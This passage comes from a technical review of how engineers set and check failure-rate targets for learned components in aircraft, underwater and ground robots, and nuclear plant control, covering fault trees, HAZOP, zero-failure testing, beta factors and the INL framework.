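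The measured rate can differ from the true one. Pai allows a difference of 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124, and accepts a probability of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. A general statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives a minimum of 26,393 independent images. He notes that this bound is pessimistic and that other methods might need fewer. At 12 images per approach, 2,200 approaches would supply enough images, but images from the same approach are too similar to count as independent. To be safe, a team would use one image from each approach and would need 26,393 approaches.

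Even a perfect result on single images wouldn't test the limit of 0.0002 per sign, because the binomial formula can't link image results to that limit when the images depend on one another. To test the limit, the team has to run whole sequences through the network and the confirmation rule together and count the signs the system misses. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, the team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to support the limit with 95% confidence.

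Any such result holds only for the inputs the team assumed. Pai therefore wants engineers to describe the operating conditions carefully, including unusual and extreme images, and to design the system so that the network receives only images they developed it to handle. He leaves distorted images for later work.

The paper derives the requirements and explains why they should be valid, but it doesn't report whether any network meets them, and it leaves a proper validation of the method to future research. Its main contribution to combining FMEA with PRA is a way to turn a limit at the top of a fault tree into a number that developers can train towards. Apart from the corrected tree, which includes a missing alert as a separate item, it provides little evidence that the analysis finds more hazards.

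### Aviation's rules for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to help fill the gap left by traditional software guidelines. According to Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021), the agency wanted to shift the emphasis to the data and the learning process. Developers would have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and verify the training itself. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample also performs well enough on new data in operation.

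A joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean had already adapted the usual development process in 2020. Engineers often draw this process as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The project turned the V into a W by adding steps in the middle for preparing the data and for training and checking the model.

Like the traditional approach to software, much of this relies on a careful process. Such a process would help with faded signs, for example, by making the team check whether the training data include any, but the team would still need to know how many misses are acceptable. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Pai points out that it doesn't explain how to derive a requirement for the model from a safety objective, which measures to choose, or what values would be acceptable. He tries to supply that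 step with his calculation, and has contributed parts of the work to the committees writing industry standards for learned components in aircraft.

None of the European guidance has yet become binding law for aircraft. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

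EASA (2026) has released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the person in charge may be remote or absent. Designers of a braking system in that category could no longer cite an attentive pilot to justify a minor rating, so the calculation would start from a stricter limit.

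The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research into a different way of justifying such systems. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system that uses neural networks and images from three cameras to steer an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. They assume that it needs the strictest development level, because their earlier example had only minor consequences and was too simple to be a demanding test.

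Paul and colleagues' method requires a structured argument for three properties: the specification describes what people need, the product meets the specification, and anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative for software that existing standards can't cover, although the report is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues also list failures separately for the complete system, the subsystem that recognises the runway, and the neural network inside that subsystem. A team using both approaches could take the causes of failure from a list like this and the numerical limit from a fault tree like Pai's.

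## Underwater and ground robots: estimating how often the model fails

Pai derives how often the aircraft's network can be allowed to miss a sign, but a team still has to show that its own model meets such a requirement. Dong and colleagues offer a method for this that starts with a list of hazards, uses fault trees, and ends with an estimate of how often an image classifier is wrong. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot.

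Dong and colleagues use a HAZOP in place of FMEA. They use fault trees for the PRA part of their method but don't calculate an accident frequency.

### From a HAZOP to a basic event

The underwater vehicle is meant for inspecting equipment such as oil pipelines and the power cables of wind farms. In the simulation it follows a route through a tank, recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and then docks. Dong and colleagues first list what a mission must achieve. For example, the vehicle has to keep a safe distance from every asset it recognises. They then apply guide words to the data that pass between parts of the system. One line of their worksheet, slightly reworded, is:

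| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flow | From object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
| Guide word | Wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance to assets; collision; failed inspection |
| Mitigation | Acoustic guidance; a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects; keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain |

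An FMEA row for the detector would contain much the same information. The HAZOP team reaches it by analyzing the data flow rather than the detector itself.

The row can't go directly into a fault tree, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out each path from a cause to a consequence as a chain of events. One chain starts when the vehicle misclassifies an asset and ends when it comes too close. This chain becomes a branch of the fault tree for "loss of a safe distance to assets", with the misclassification as a basic event at the bottom. The analysts add a gate where chains meet. For instance, they would use an AND gate if acoustic guidance could keep the vehicle clear by itself.

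A team could now divide a limit for the top event among the basic events, as Pai does. Dong and colleagues suggest basing that limit on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expect a lack of data on human accident rates in this work. The vehicle therefore has no numerical target, and most of the paper is about the misclassification probability.

### A HAZOP of the model's development and layers

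"Misclassification" is a short entry for something with so many possible causes. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022), researchers from the same project look for those causes on the same vehicle. Their method, HILLS, repeats the HAZOP on three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the layers inside the model. These are typical rows:

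| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No data from camera to classifier | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends nothing | Acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes when labelling | Check the labels |
| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Filters of an unsuitable size | Choose a size that suits the data |

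Qi and colleagues add guide words for learned components. "Perturbed" covers attacks, such as adding harmful examples to the training data, and "incapable" covers data that nobody can label. They call problems on the two lower levels latent hazards, because a wrong label can't damage a pipeline until the model acts on it.

The development level resembles Torc's FMEA of the machine-learning pipeline but, unlike Torc's first version, it included labelling from the start. The rows about the inside of the model are less convincing because most of them describe poor design choices, with remedies such as "use deeper layers" that a developer would probably try anyway after a bad test result. Qi and colleagues say that a team may stop before this level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels.

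They also suggest that a hazard appearing at several points in the worksheet, as the erratic trajectory does, may happen more often and deserve priority. Inferring frequency this way is risky because the number of rows depends on how finely the team has divided the system. They connect the levels by looking for shared guide words, so "no localisation" on one level might be linked to "no action" on another, but they concede that the choice of guide words is subjective. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, but its numbers are only illustrative.

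The paper gives examples of hazards but no total, and it doesn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle. It therefore provides little evidence of how many extra hazards the additional levels reveal.

### Estimating the error rate cell by cell

Dong and colleagues define the failure probability as Pai does. To estimate it, they divide the inputs into small cells, extending a model from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The estimate takes four steps:

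1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. This relies on earlier research which found that, in real image collections, pictures of different things always differ by some minimum amount.
2. Estimate how often the system will meet each cell, from data collected in use.
3. Generate random variations within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. Because the whole cell has one correct label, nobody has to label the variations.
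4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, add up the results, and work out how uncertain the total is.

Suppose an inspection vehicle photographs power cables and three cells cover all its pictures, a far coarser division than the method is designed for. The team has a log of 1,000 pictures from past dives.

| Cell | Share of the log | Errors in tests | Error rate | Share × error rate |
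|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cable | 0.90 | 10 of 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Half buried in sand | 0.08 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Overgrown with seaweed | 0.02 | 20 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | | **0.0065** |

Overgrown cables make up 2% of the log but only 0.9% of the tests, so dividing all 50 errors by all 11,100 tests would give an error rate of 0.0045, which is too low.

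Both the shares and the error rates are estimates. If they are independent, the variance that each cell adds to the total is

e² · V(s) + s² · V(e) + V(s) · V(e),

where s is the share, e the error rate, and V the variance of each estimate. For seaweed, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.0044 and the error rate one of 0.04, so the cell adds about 0.0000015. All three cells together come to 0.0000017, and the square root of that, 0.0013, is the standard deviation of the total. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is then

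0.0065 + 1.96 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.009.

The seaweed cell contributes 86% of the variance. The team would therefore learn most from testing more overgrown cables and from logging more dives.

The independence assumption can't be strictly true, because the shares add up to 1, so a higher share for one cell means lower shares for the others. In this example the effect is negligible. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify in practice and adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

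### What the estimates look like on real data

Dong and colleagues compare their estimates with the ordinary test error, the share of unseen examples that the model gets wrong. Three of their datasets consist of points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 or 250,000 cells. The other two are standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. For these they also try adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered slightly to fool it.

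| Data | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 32% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16% | 9.7% |

The method assumes that its data follow the operational profile. If the test examples do too, the test error is itself a fair estimate of the failure probability, and the two columns should roughly agree. For the sparse points, they differ by a factor of almost ten, which should worry anyone who wants to put the right-hand column in a fault tree.

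Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates for the points to robust models, whose answers rarely change when an input changes slightly. Another likely reason is that, in cells with no data, the method takes the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the correct label. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts every answer as correct. Dong and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest having people label these cells.

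The low figure for the digits comes from how the cells are weighted. When every cell counts equally, the error rate of the model with ordinary training is higher than its test error, but the estimated operational profile gives most of the weight to cells that the model handles well. A mistake in that profile could easily make the result several times too high or too low.

For the photographs, the method may instead overestimate how often the model fails. It assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, so it tests the model on many images with random changes to the pixels. If a real camera rarely produces such images, the 32% estimate is far too high. The choice between test error and the new estimate matters because test error favours ordinary training, while the new estimate favours adversarial training.

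The confidence bounds don't account for any of this uncertainty. In the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the bound is 0.4899%. That small margin accounts for only sampling error, and it is valid only if all the assumptions hold.

### From a square to a camera image

The vehicle's pictures are harder to divide into cells than points in a square, because each picture consists of 196,608 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in two would produce more than 10^59,000 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those. They test only a random selection of cells around pictures they already have.

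This makes the calculation feasible but adds sources of error. The compression keeps the objects recognisable but blurs the background, which could matter if murky water causes the mistakes. A scene that nobody has photographed gets no cell. The confidence bound also leaves out error in the profile and in the individual cells' error rates, on the assumption that the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

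The paper plots the estimates for the robots as curves that settle as more cells are tested. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability. But Dong and colleagues found that the same training can harm reliability on the ground robot, a four-wheeled machine that had to recognise five traffic signs. The ground robot's average precision, a score that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones, fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

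In another trial, on a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, the method's result agreed with that from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling technique on a small problem, but it can't show that the method works for images.

The estimates also cover only part of what the detector does. Dong and colleagues do not estimate how reliably it locates objects, detects them in time and keeps track of them, which they leave to future work. They doubt that any other method for learned components achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

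### What 30,000 clean trials prove

A simpler approach avoids cells and compression altogether: draw inputs at random from real use and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below 0.0001, the team needs enough trials that a model at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

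0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 independent trials without a failure support a failure probability below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues use a close approximation of this calculation to find the number of trials.

Engineers call this zero-failure testing. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), it is common in mechanical and electrical engineering, where each run can be expensive and experiments are often small.

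A model that meets the limit can still fail this test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 74% chance. A team that decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 47,400 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) allows for failures from the outset and bases the number of trials on how precisely their rate must be estimated. By its formula, if a model fails half as often as the limit allows, estimating its failure rate to within half the limit takes about 77,000 trials.

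For the fault tree, an analyst needs a distribution as well as an upper limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates this with the test results. The average of the updated distribution is

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

which for 30,000 clean trials is about 0.000033, a third of the limit.

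All these figures require independent trials, and pictures of the same object are not independent, just as the aircraft's 12 images of one sign were not. A camera taking ten pictures a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but if each object stays in view for three seconds, the team may have run as few as 1,000 trials, which support a limit no lower than 0.003. For this reason, Dong and colleagues count only the first picture in which an object appears large enough. Even then, trials on 1,000 objects from one dive are not fully independent, because the objects share the same water and light.

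The trials must also match the conditions in service. Suppose a vehicle passes 30,000 independent trials in clear water, where it never fails. In service, 1% of its pictures come from murky water, and it misclassifies 2% of those. Its failure probability is then 0.0002, twice the limit, and more trials in clear water would never reveal this.

### Why a larger test set may not help

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image collections can't support failure estimates at all, because nobody chose the images at random. Their argument rests on a formula from survey statistics for the average squared error of a measured accuracy:

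E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of possible images, n the number tested, and σ² the variance of the model's accuracy across all images. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model handles it correctly. If people tend to photograph cables on bright days, and the model does best on bright days, ρ is positive. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that with a correlation of only 0.1, a test set containing half of all possible images would estimate the model's accuracy no better than 100 images chosen at random.

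Nobody can measure ρ from the test set alone. In the worst case, the error doesn't shrink as the set grows, so a large test set doesn't by itself guarantee a small error. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that current estimates are probably far from the truth. The formula doesn't show this, because the worst case may not be typical, but they also cite studies in which classifiers did much worse on images from new collections.

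They allow an exception that suits robots fairly well. If a hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, it can test a model on every X-ray it took in one year and treat them as a random sample for that hospital. An inspection company could similarly keep every picture from a year of dives and test its model on them. The result would apply to that company's sites but might not apply to others.

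### Estimates for separate conditions

Some newer work uses cells that a safety engineer can recognise. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide driving into situations such as fog at dawn or dusk and estimate a detector's reliability in each. They argue that a single failure rate with independent trials rarely suits a learned component. Their test used a recent object detector on a public collection of road pictures:

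| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The overall figure barely reflects how the model performs in fog. The estimate for fog is also very uncertain, because finding 5 of 22 people is compatible with a true share from about 0.10 to 0.44. This range may be too narrow, because Herd and colleagues count each person as a separate trial even though people in the same picture share the same fog.

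When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the average was again 0.65, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large as when they pooled all the people. Part of the difference comes from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. The method also depends on assigning pictures to the right situation. When they deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, the detector appeared better in fog than it was.

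These situations are much coarser than Dong and colleagues' cells, and the error rate may still vary within each one. But they are more useful for linking a HAZOP or FMEA to a fault tree. An analyst who finds "fog" in the worksheet can look up the detector's error rate in fog and give fog its own branch, as the warehouse team did with dust. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work, so they haven't shown what happens when fog affects two sensors at once.

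*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of cooperating language models, handles uncertainty about the mix of conditions by replacing each fixed share with a range. We can try this approach on the three kinds of cable. Suppose the log had held only 50 pictures: 45 of bare cable, 4 of half-buried cable and 1 of seaweed. The analyst adds a small number of imaginary pictures, here two, without deciding which cell they belong to. If both show bare cable, the failure probability is 0.0063. If both show seaweed, it is 0.0139. The single estimate of 0.0065 is close to the low end of that range.

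The mix of inputs can matter even more for a model with many uses. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were of the first kind and 20% of the second, the model would answer about 84% correctly. Reversing the proportions would lower that to about 62%. These two mixes are invented, and those in the evaluation were also only illustrative.

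Service records can also leave an assessor unsure which types of failure have occurred, for instance whether the software missed something or raised a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives the lowest confidence in a reliability claim that is consistent with what the assessor does know. This bound is safer to use in a fault tree than a best guess, but meeting the same target then requires more evidence.

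### What survives retraining

After retraining, the team restarts its count of failure-free trials from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model. The team can still use the HAZOP and the fault tree, subject to the same review as at the warehouse. It can also still use the log of past dives, as long as the vehicle does the same work. In the cable example, the team would keep the column of shares and measure the error rates again.

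The ground robot shows why error rates measured before adversarial training can't be reused afterwards. Average precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 for the cross sign, but from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. The method of Herd and colleagues, which adds new observations to old ones, assumes that the failure rate in each situation stays roughly constant, so it would also have to discard the old observations after such training.

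A team that has kept its labelled test pictures can run the new model on them within minutes. This works only if none of those pictures were used in the retraining. If the team retrains on the pictures that the old model got wrong, as it may be tempted to, the new model's success on them gives little information about other pictures. The test pictures may also become less representative if the new model changes how the vehicle moves. For example, if the vehicle keeps further away from cables, they will look smaller in its pictures.

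Dong and colleagues expect a model to need several rounds of retraining and assessment before it reaches its target, and each round is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a team trains ten versions, each with a true failure probability of 0.0001, and puts each through 30,000 new trials. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the team would have to report any failed attempts along with the successes.

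## Nuclear plant control: from software faults to plant risk

Dong and colleagues could estimate how often a classifier is wrong, but not how many collisions its errors would cause. Nuclear engineers have an advantage because power plants already have PRAs that trace how component failures can lead to reactor core damage. If engineers can estimate how often a new part fails, they can add it to an existing PRA. Since 2019, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) have been developing a framework for doing this with the software that monitors and controls a plant.

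Many plants still use analog electronics, which are expensive to maintain and increasingly hard to buy. Replacing them with digital systems raises a concern about redundancy. Engineers protect a plant against breakdowns by installing several copies of the same safety equipment, but copies that run the same program also contain the same faults.

INL's framework includes every stage of the PRA up to core damage, but instead of FMEA, its analysts use STPA to search for unsafe commands. Most of the framework is for hand-written software. INL has studied a neural network separately, without linking the results to a plant's event trees.

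### Adding software to a hardware fault tree

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the framework on a reactor trip system, which shuts down the reactor by dropping control rods into the core. ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control.) In each of the system's four divisions, "bistable" processors compare measurements such as pressure with fixed limits, and other processors combine the results. If enough of the results call for a shutdown, circuit breakers open and the rods fall.

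The first stage of the framework is a hazard analysis called RESHA, which has seven steps:

1. Gather information about the system and sketch it.
2. Build a fault tree for the hardware.
3. Draw the control structure and list the unsafe commands, as in STPA.
4. Add the commands that could cause the top event to the fault tree, as software failures.
5. Add common-cause failures for each group of identical components.
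6. Find the minimal cut sets, especially those with only one or two events.
7. Look for the causes of the most critical failures and for ways to remove them.

For a bistable processor and the top event "reactor doesn't shut down", steps 3 and 4 might produce this:

| Unsafe command | Place in the fault tree |
|---|---|
| Processor sends no trip signal when pressure passes the limit | Basic event |
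| Processor sends a trip signal when nothing is wrong | None (goes to a tree for needless shutdowns) |
| Processor sends the trip signal too late | Basic event |
| Processor stops the trip signal too soon | Basic event if the breakers need a continuous signal |

In ordinary STPA, analysts don't consider redundant components until the last step. In RESHA, they draw them from the start, with one diagram for the divisions and further diagrams for the parts inside each division. A single box labelled "trip system" would not show that the divisions contain identical processors.

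An FMEA row for one silent processor would look mild, as with the baler's detectors. Step 5 makes the analyst consider all the identical processors failing at once. But the step covers only identical components, like NASA's rule of thumb, so it wouldn't have led an analyst to consider the warehouse dust. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare their fault tree with one built from an FMEA, so the demonstration doesn't show how many extra hazards RESHA finds.

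### The probability of a mistake in a program

Next, analysts estimate probabilities for the software failures in the tree, for which INL has two methods. One of them, BAHAMAS, is for software with little or no test data, and it assumes that software fails because people made mistakes while developing it. Analysts list the tasks in six stages of development, from the first concept to installation and maintenance. They then estimate the chance of a human error in each task, much as they would for an operator in a control room.

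Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, set out the calculation. If the design stage had three tasks, each with an error probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03. Reviews remove some of the mistakes. How many they remove depends on the number of reviews and on how many of the relevant kinds of check the reviewers carried out. A Bayesian network combines the six stages and gives the probability that each type of defect is still in the finished program. The last step converts defects into failures:

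P(failure of kind x) = Σ P(x | defect of type i) · P(defect of type i)

Suppose a timing defect remains with probability 0.0001 and a logic defect with probability 0.0002. If a fifth of timing defects and half of logic defects stop the processor from sending a trip signal, the probability of a missing signal is 0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.00012.

This number expresses uncertainty about whether the program contains a defect, whereas Pai's failure probability comes from random inputs. Shorthill and colleagues assume that any surviving defect causes a failure, even if only a rare combination of measurements would trigger it in practice. This assumption is cautious, but it can't be literally true, because then a single successful test of the trip signal would prove that the program had no defect that could suppress it.

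BAHAMAS would cover only part of the problem for a trained network, because the network can give a wrong output for a new input even if nobody made a mistake in developing it. BAHAMAS could still be useful alongside a process FMEA like Torc's, whose occurrence ratings are largely guesses. An analyst could treat labelling as one of the development tasks and estimate the chance that bad labels get past the reviewers.

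INL's other method, ORCAS, starts from defects that developers have recorded. Analysts sort the defects by type and use a table of percentages to link each type to the four kinds of unsafe command. Shorthill and colleagues used a language model to speed up the sorting, and tried it on defect reports from database software and from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Percentages derived from database software may not apply to a reactor's trip system, which is much simpler and more strictly tested.

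### The beta factor

Analysts also have to estimate how often several processors fail together. INL uses a version of the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with the other components in its group. The model assumes that the whole group fails whenever such a cause occurs.

Take two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. If they are independent, they fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If a tenth of the failures are shared, then β = 0.1 and

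P(both fail) = β · Q + ((1 − β) · Q)² = 0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴,

where Q is the failure probability of one channel. The result is a hundred times higher than for independent channels. More than 99% of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of channels, so adding channels hardly helps:

| β | Both of two channels fail | All of four channels fail |
|---|---|---|
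| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

The choice of β therefore largely determines the result. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which two INL researchers prepared and the regulator published in June 2026, lists values from several industries:

| Equipment | β | Origin |
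|---|---|---|
| Hardwired safety system | 0.03 | Norwegian offshore handbook |
| Programmable safety system | 0.05 | Norwegian offshore handbook |
| Standard industrial controller | 0.07 | Norwegian offshore handbook |
| Digital components in general | 0.05 | Interim proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) |
| Identical copies of software | 1 | Common assumption in Nordic nuclear studies |

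The last value is so much higher because copies of a program all fail if they all receive the input that triggers a defect, whereas copies of a hardware component usually wear out at different times.

Zhang and colleagues use a much lower value for the software of the bistable processors. They divide its failures as follows:

| Software failure affects | Probability (per million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
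| One processor | 155.4 | 83.1% |
| All processors in one division | 23.2 | 12.4% |
| All processors in all four divisions | 8.5 | 4.5% |
| Total | 187.1 | 100% |

Together, the two kinds of shared failure amount to a β of about 0.17. If every software failure affected all four divisions, the figure in the third row would be 187 instead of 8.5, or 22 times as high. A β below 1 is reasonable if the copies often receive different data, or if many failures come from faulty communication with a single processor. But such a value is hard to reconcile with the assumption in the 2024 version of BAHAMAS that a surviving defect always causes a failure, because then all the copies would fail. The NRC report criticises a longer INL study from 2021, which used the same total, for relying on hypothetical beta factors. It describes this as a limitation for licensing decisions, which need empirical data.

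β is 1 when two channels run the same trained model on the same input, as it was for the baler's second camera. If the channels have separate sensors, their inputs differ slightly and β may be a little lower. Two different networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, as the truck's two detectors did with people behind car doors.

For rare failures in two equally reliable channels, β nearly equals the correlation between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.60 between neural networks, which suggests that the table's values for controllers and hardwired systems are much too low for redundant networks. However, their figure can't serve as a measured β for a safety system.

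The beta factor also averages over conditions. EPRI proposes that analysts explicitly model the dependencies they know about, as the warehouse team did with dust, and use a factor such as 0.05 only for the remaining common causes.

### From the trip system to the reactor core

With all the hardware and software probabilities in the fault tree, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the digital trip system would fail about 1.27 times in a million demands. The largest contributor is a mechanical common-cause failure that keeps the control rods from dropping. The older analog system, which has two divisions, would fail 4.29 times in a million demands. The digital figure is about 30% of the analog one, not about 50% as the article states.

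The next step is an event tree for a generic pressurized-water reactor. The initiating event is a general plant transient, a disturbance after which the reactor should shut down. The tree has 145 accident sequences that end in core damage, of which 16 have a frequency above zero in the results. They fall into three groups:

| Accident sequences | Analog: core damage per million reactor-years | Digital: core damage per million reactor-years |
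|---|---|---|
| Trip fails, relief valves stay closed, and long-term cooling can't start | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Trip fails, followed by other failures | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Sequences unaffected by the change of trip system | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Total | 1.07 | 0.64 |

The first two rows fall by 70%, as does the failure probability of the trip system. The total falls by only 40%, and even a perfect trip system could not bring it below 0.46. An analyst who looked only at the trip system would not know how much a further improvement would reduce the total.

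The new design is digital and also has twice as many divisions, so the comparison doesn't show that digital systems are safer than analog ones. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to digitalization, but some or all of it could come from the extra redundancy.

A software failure in the bistable processors of all four divisions has a probability of 8.5 in a million, but the whole system supposedly fails with a probability of only 1.27 in a million. The software failure therefore can't be enough to disable the system in this fault tree. Something must back up the processors, perhaps operators who can trip the reactor by hand, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain what. Their conclusion that shared software failures have no significant effect on the system depends on that backup.

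As a rough check, suppose that shared software failures account for 1% of the system's failures. If every software failure affected all four divisions, shared failures would be 22 times as frequent, raising the system's failure probability by about a fifth and the core damage frequency by about 6%. If the 1% figure is right, the conclusion holds even with a large error in β. It might not hold if the backup failed for the same reason as the software.

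The plant is generic, and the hardware probabilities come from earlier publications. Shorthill and colleagues warn that the analyses in the 2024 report demonstrate a method and do not "fully reflect the reality of any specific digital control system", because the researchers had limited information on design and testing. The same applies to the 2021 demonstration, which leaves the verification of RESHA and BAHAMAS to later work. The calculation shows that analysts can trace a software failure to core damage, but a plant owner couldn't use the resulting frequency.

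### Forty-three events in eight years

Better data would help, but there is little of it even for ordinary digital equipment. The NRC report draws on the 1,580 event reports that US nuclear plants filed with the regulator from 2016 to 2023. A keyword search found 206 that might involve digital control systems, and a manual check confirmed 43 of them. Hardware had failed in 23 of these and software in 20. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in the same period.

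To turn these counts into failure probabilities, we need to know how often the equipment had to work. For the relays in older protection systems, the report has about 24 failures in 974,417 demands, or a probability of about 0.000025 per demand. It has no count of demands or operating hours for the equipment in the 43 digital events. The report describes a plan to look for this information in other databases.

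A second database, run by the nuclear industry, contains 636 events from 1997 to 2023 that might involve digital equipment. More than half were in radiation monitors and plant computers, which PRAs generally leave out. The causes are mostly unknown:

| Type of failure | Events | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 489 | 433 (89%) |
| Software | 178 | 109 (61%) |

(The two types add up to more than 636 because 31 events involved both.) If analysts don't know why a component failed, they can't tell whether the cause could also have affected its neighbours, so these records are of little use for estimating β.

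Even well-documented events can support very different estimates of β. An earlier EPRI study, which the NRC report summarises, examined 49 events in the safety systems of US plants from 1987 to 2006. In 27 of them, the same defect was present in several redundant channels, but none led to an actual common-cause failure of a whole system. β is therefore 0.55 (27 out of 49) if every shared defect counts, but zero if only actual failures of whole systems count. EPRI points out that safety systems rarely have to act, so a defect can remain in all the channels for years without consequences.

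An older study for the NRC calculated how the choice of β affects the unavailability of a digital system that starts emergency cooling. The system was unavailable 1.7 millionths of the time with an assumed β of 0.01 and 42 millionths of the time with an assumed β of 0.2, about 25 times as much. The hardware data varied almost as widely. With monthly checks, the failure probability of a processor was 0.00086 based on nuclear experience and 0.019 based on data from offshore platforms.

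Learned components have a shorter history, and retraining can make their earlier failure records obsolete. INL's method for these components uses the training data instead.

### Checking a network against its training data

Shorthill and colleagues tested this method, called DARE, on a neural network for EBR-II, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. When a pump slows and less coolant flows through the core, the fuel heats up. It is hottest at its centre, where it's generally impossible to place a sensor. The network predicts the temperature there from the total coolant flow and the coolant temperature above the core. Its predictions are meant to guide operators through such an accident.

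DARE runs alongside the network. For each new case, it compares the inputs and the prediction with the nearest training examples and calculates a score:

r = Q · (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

Q measures how well the network performs on its training data, N is the number of training examples compared with the new case, and each K measures how close one of those examples is to the new case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the tests, Shorthill and colleagues set Q to 1, and N was 3. If r is below 0.5, the control system discards the prediction and falls back on a method that doesn't use a learned model.

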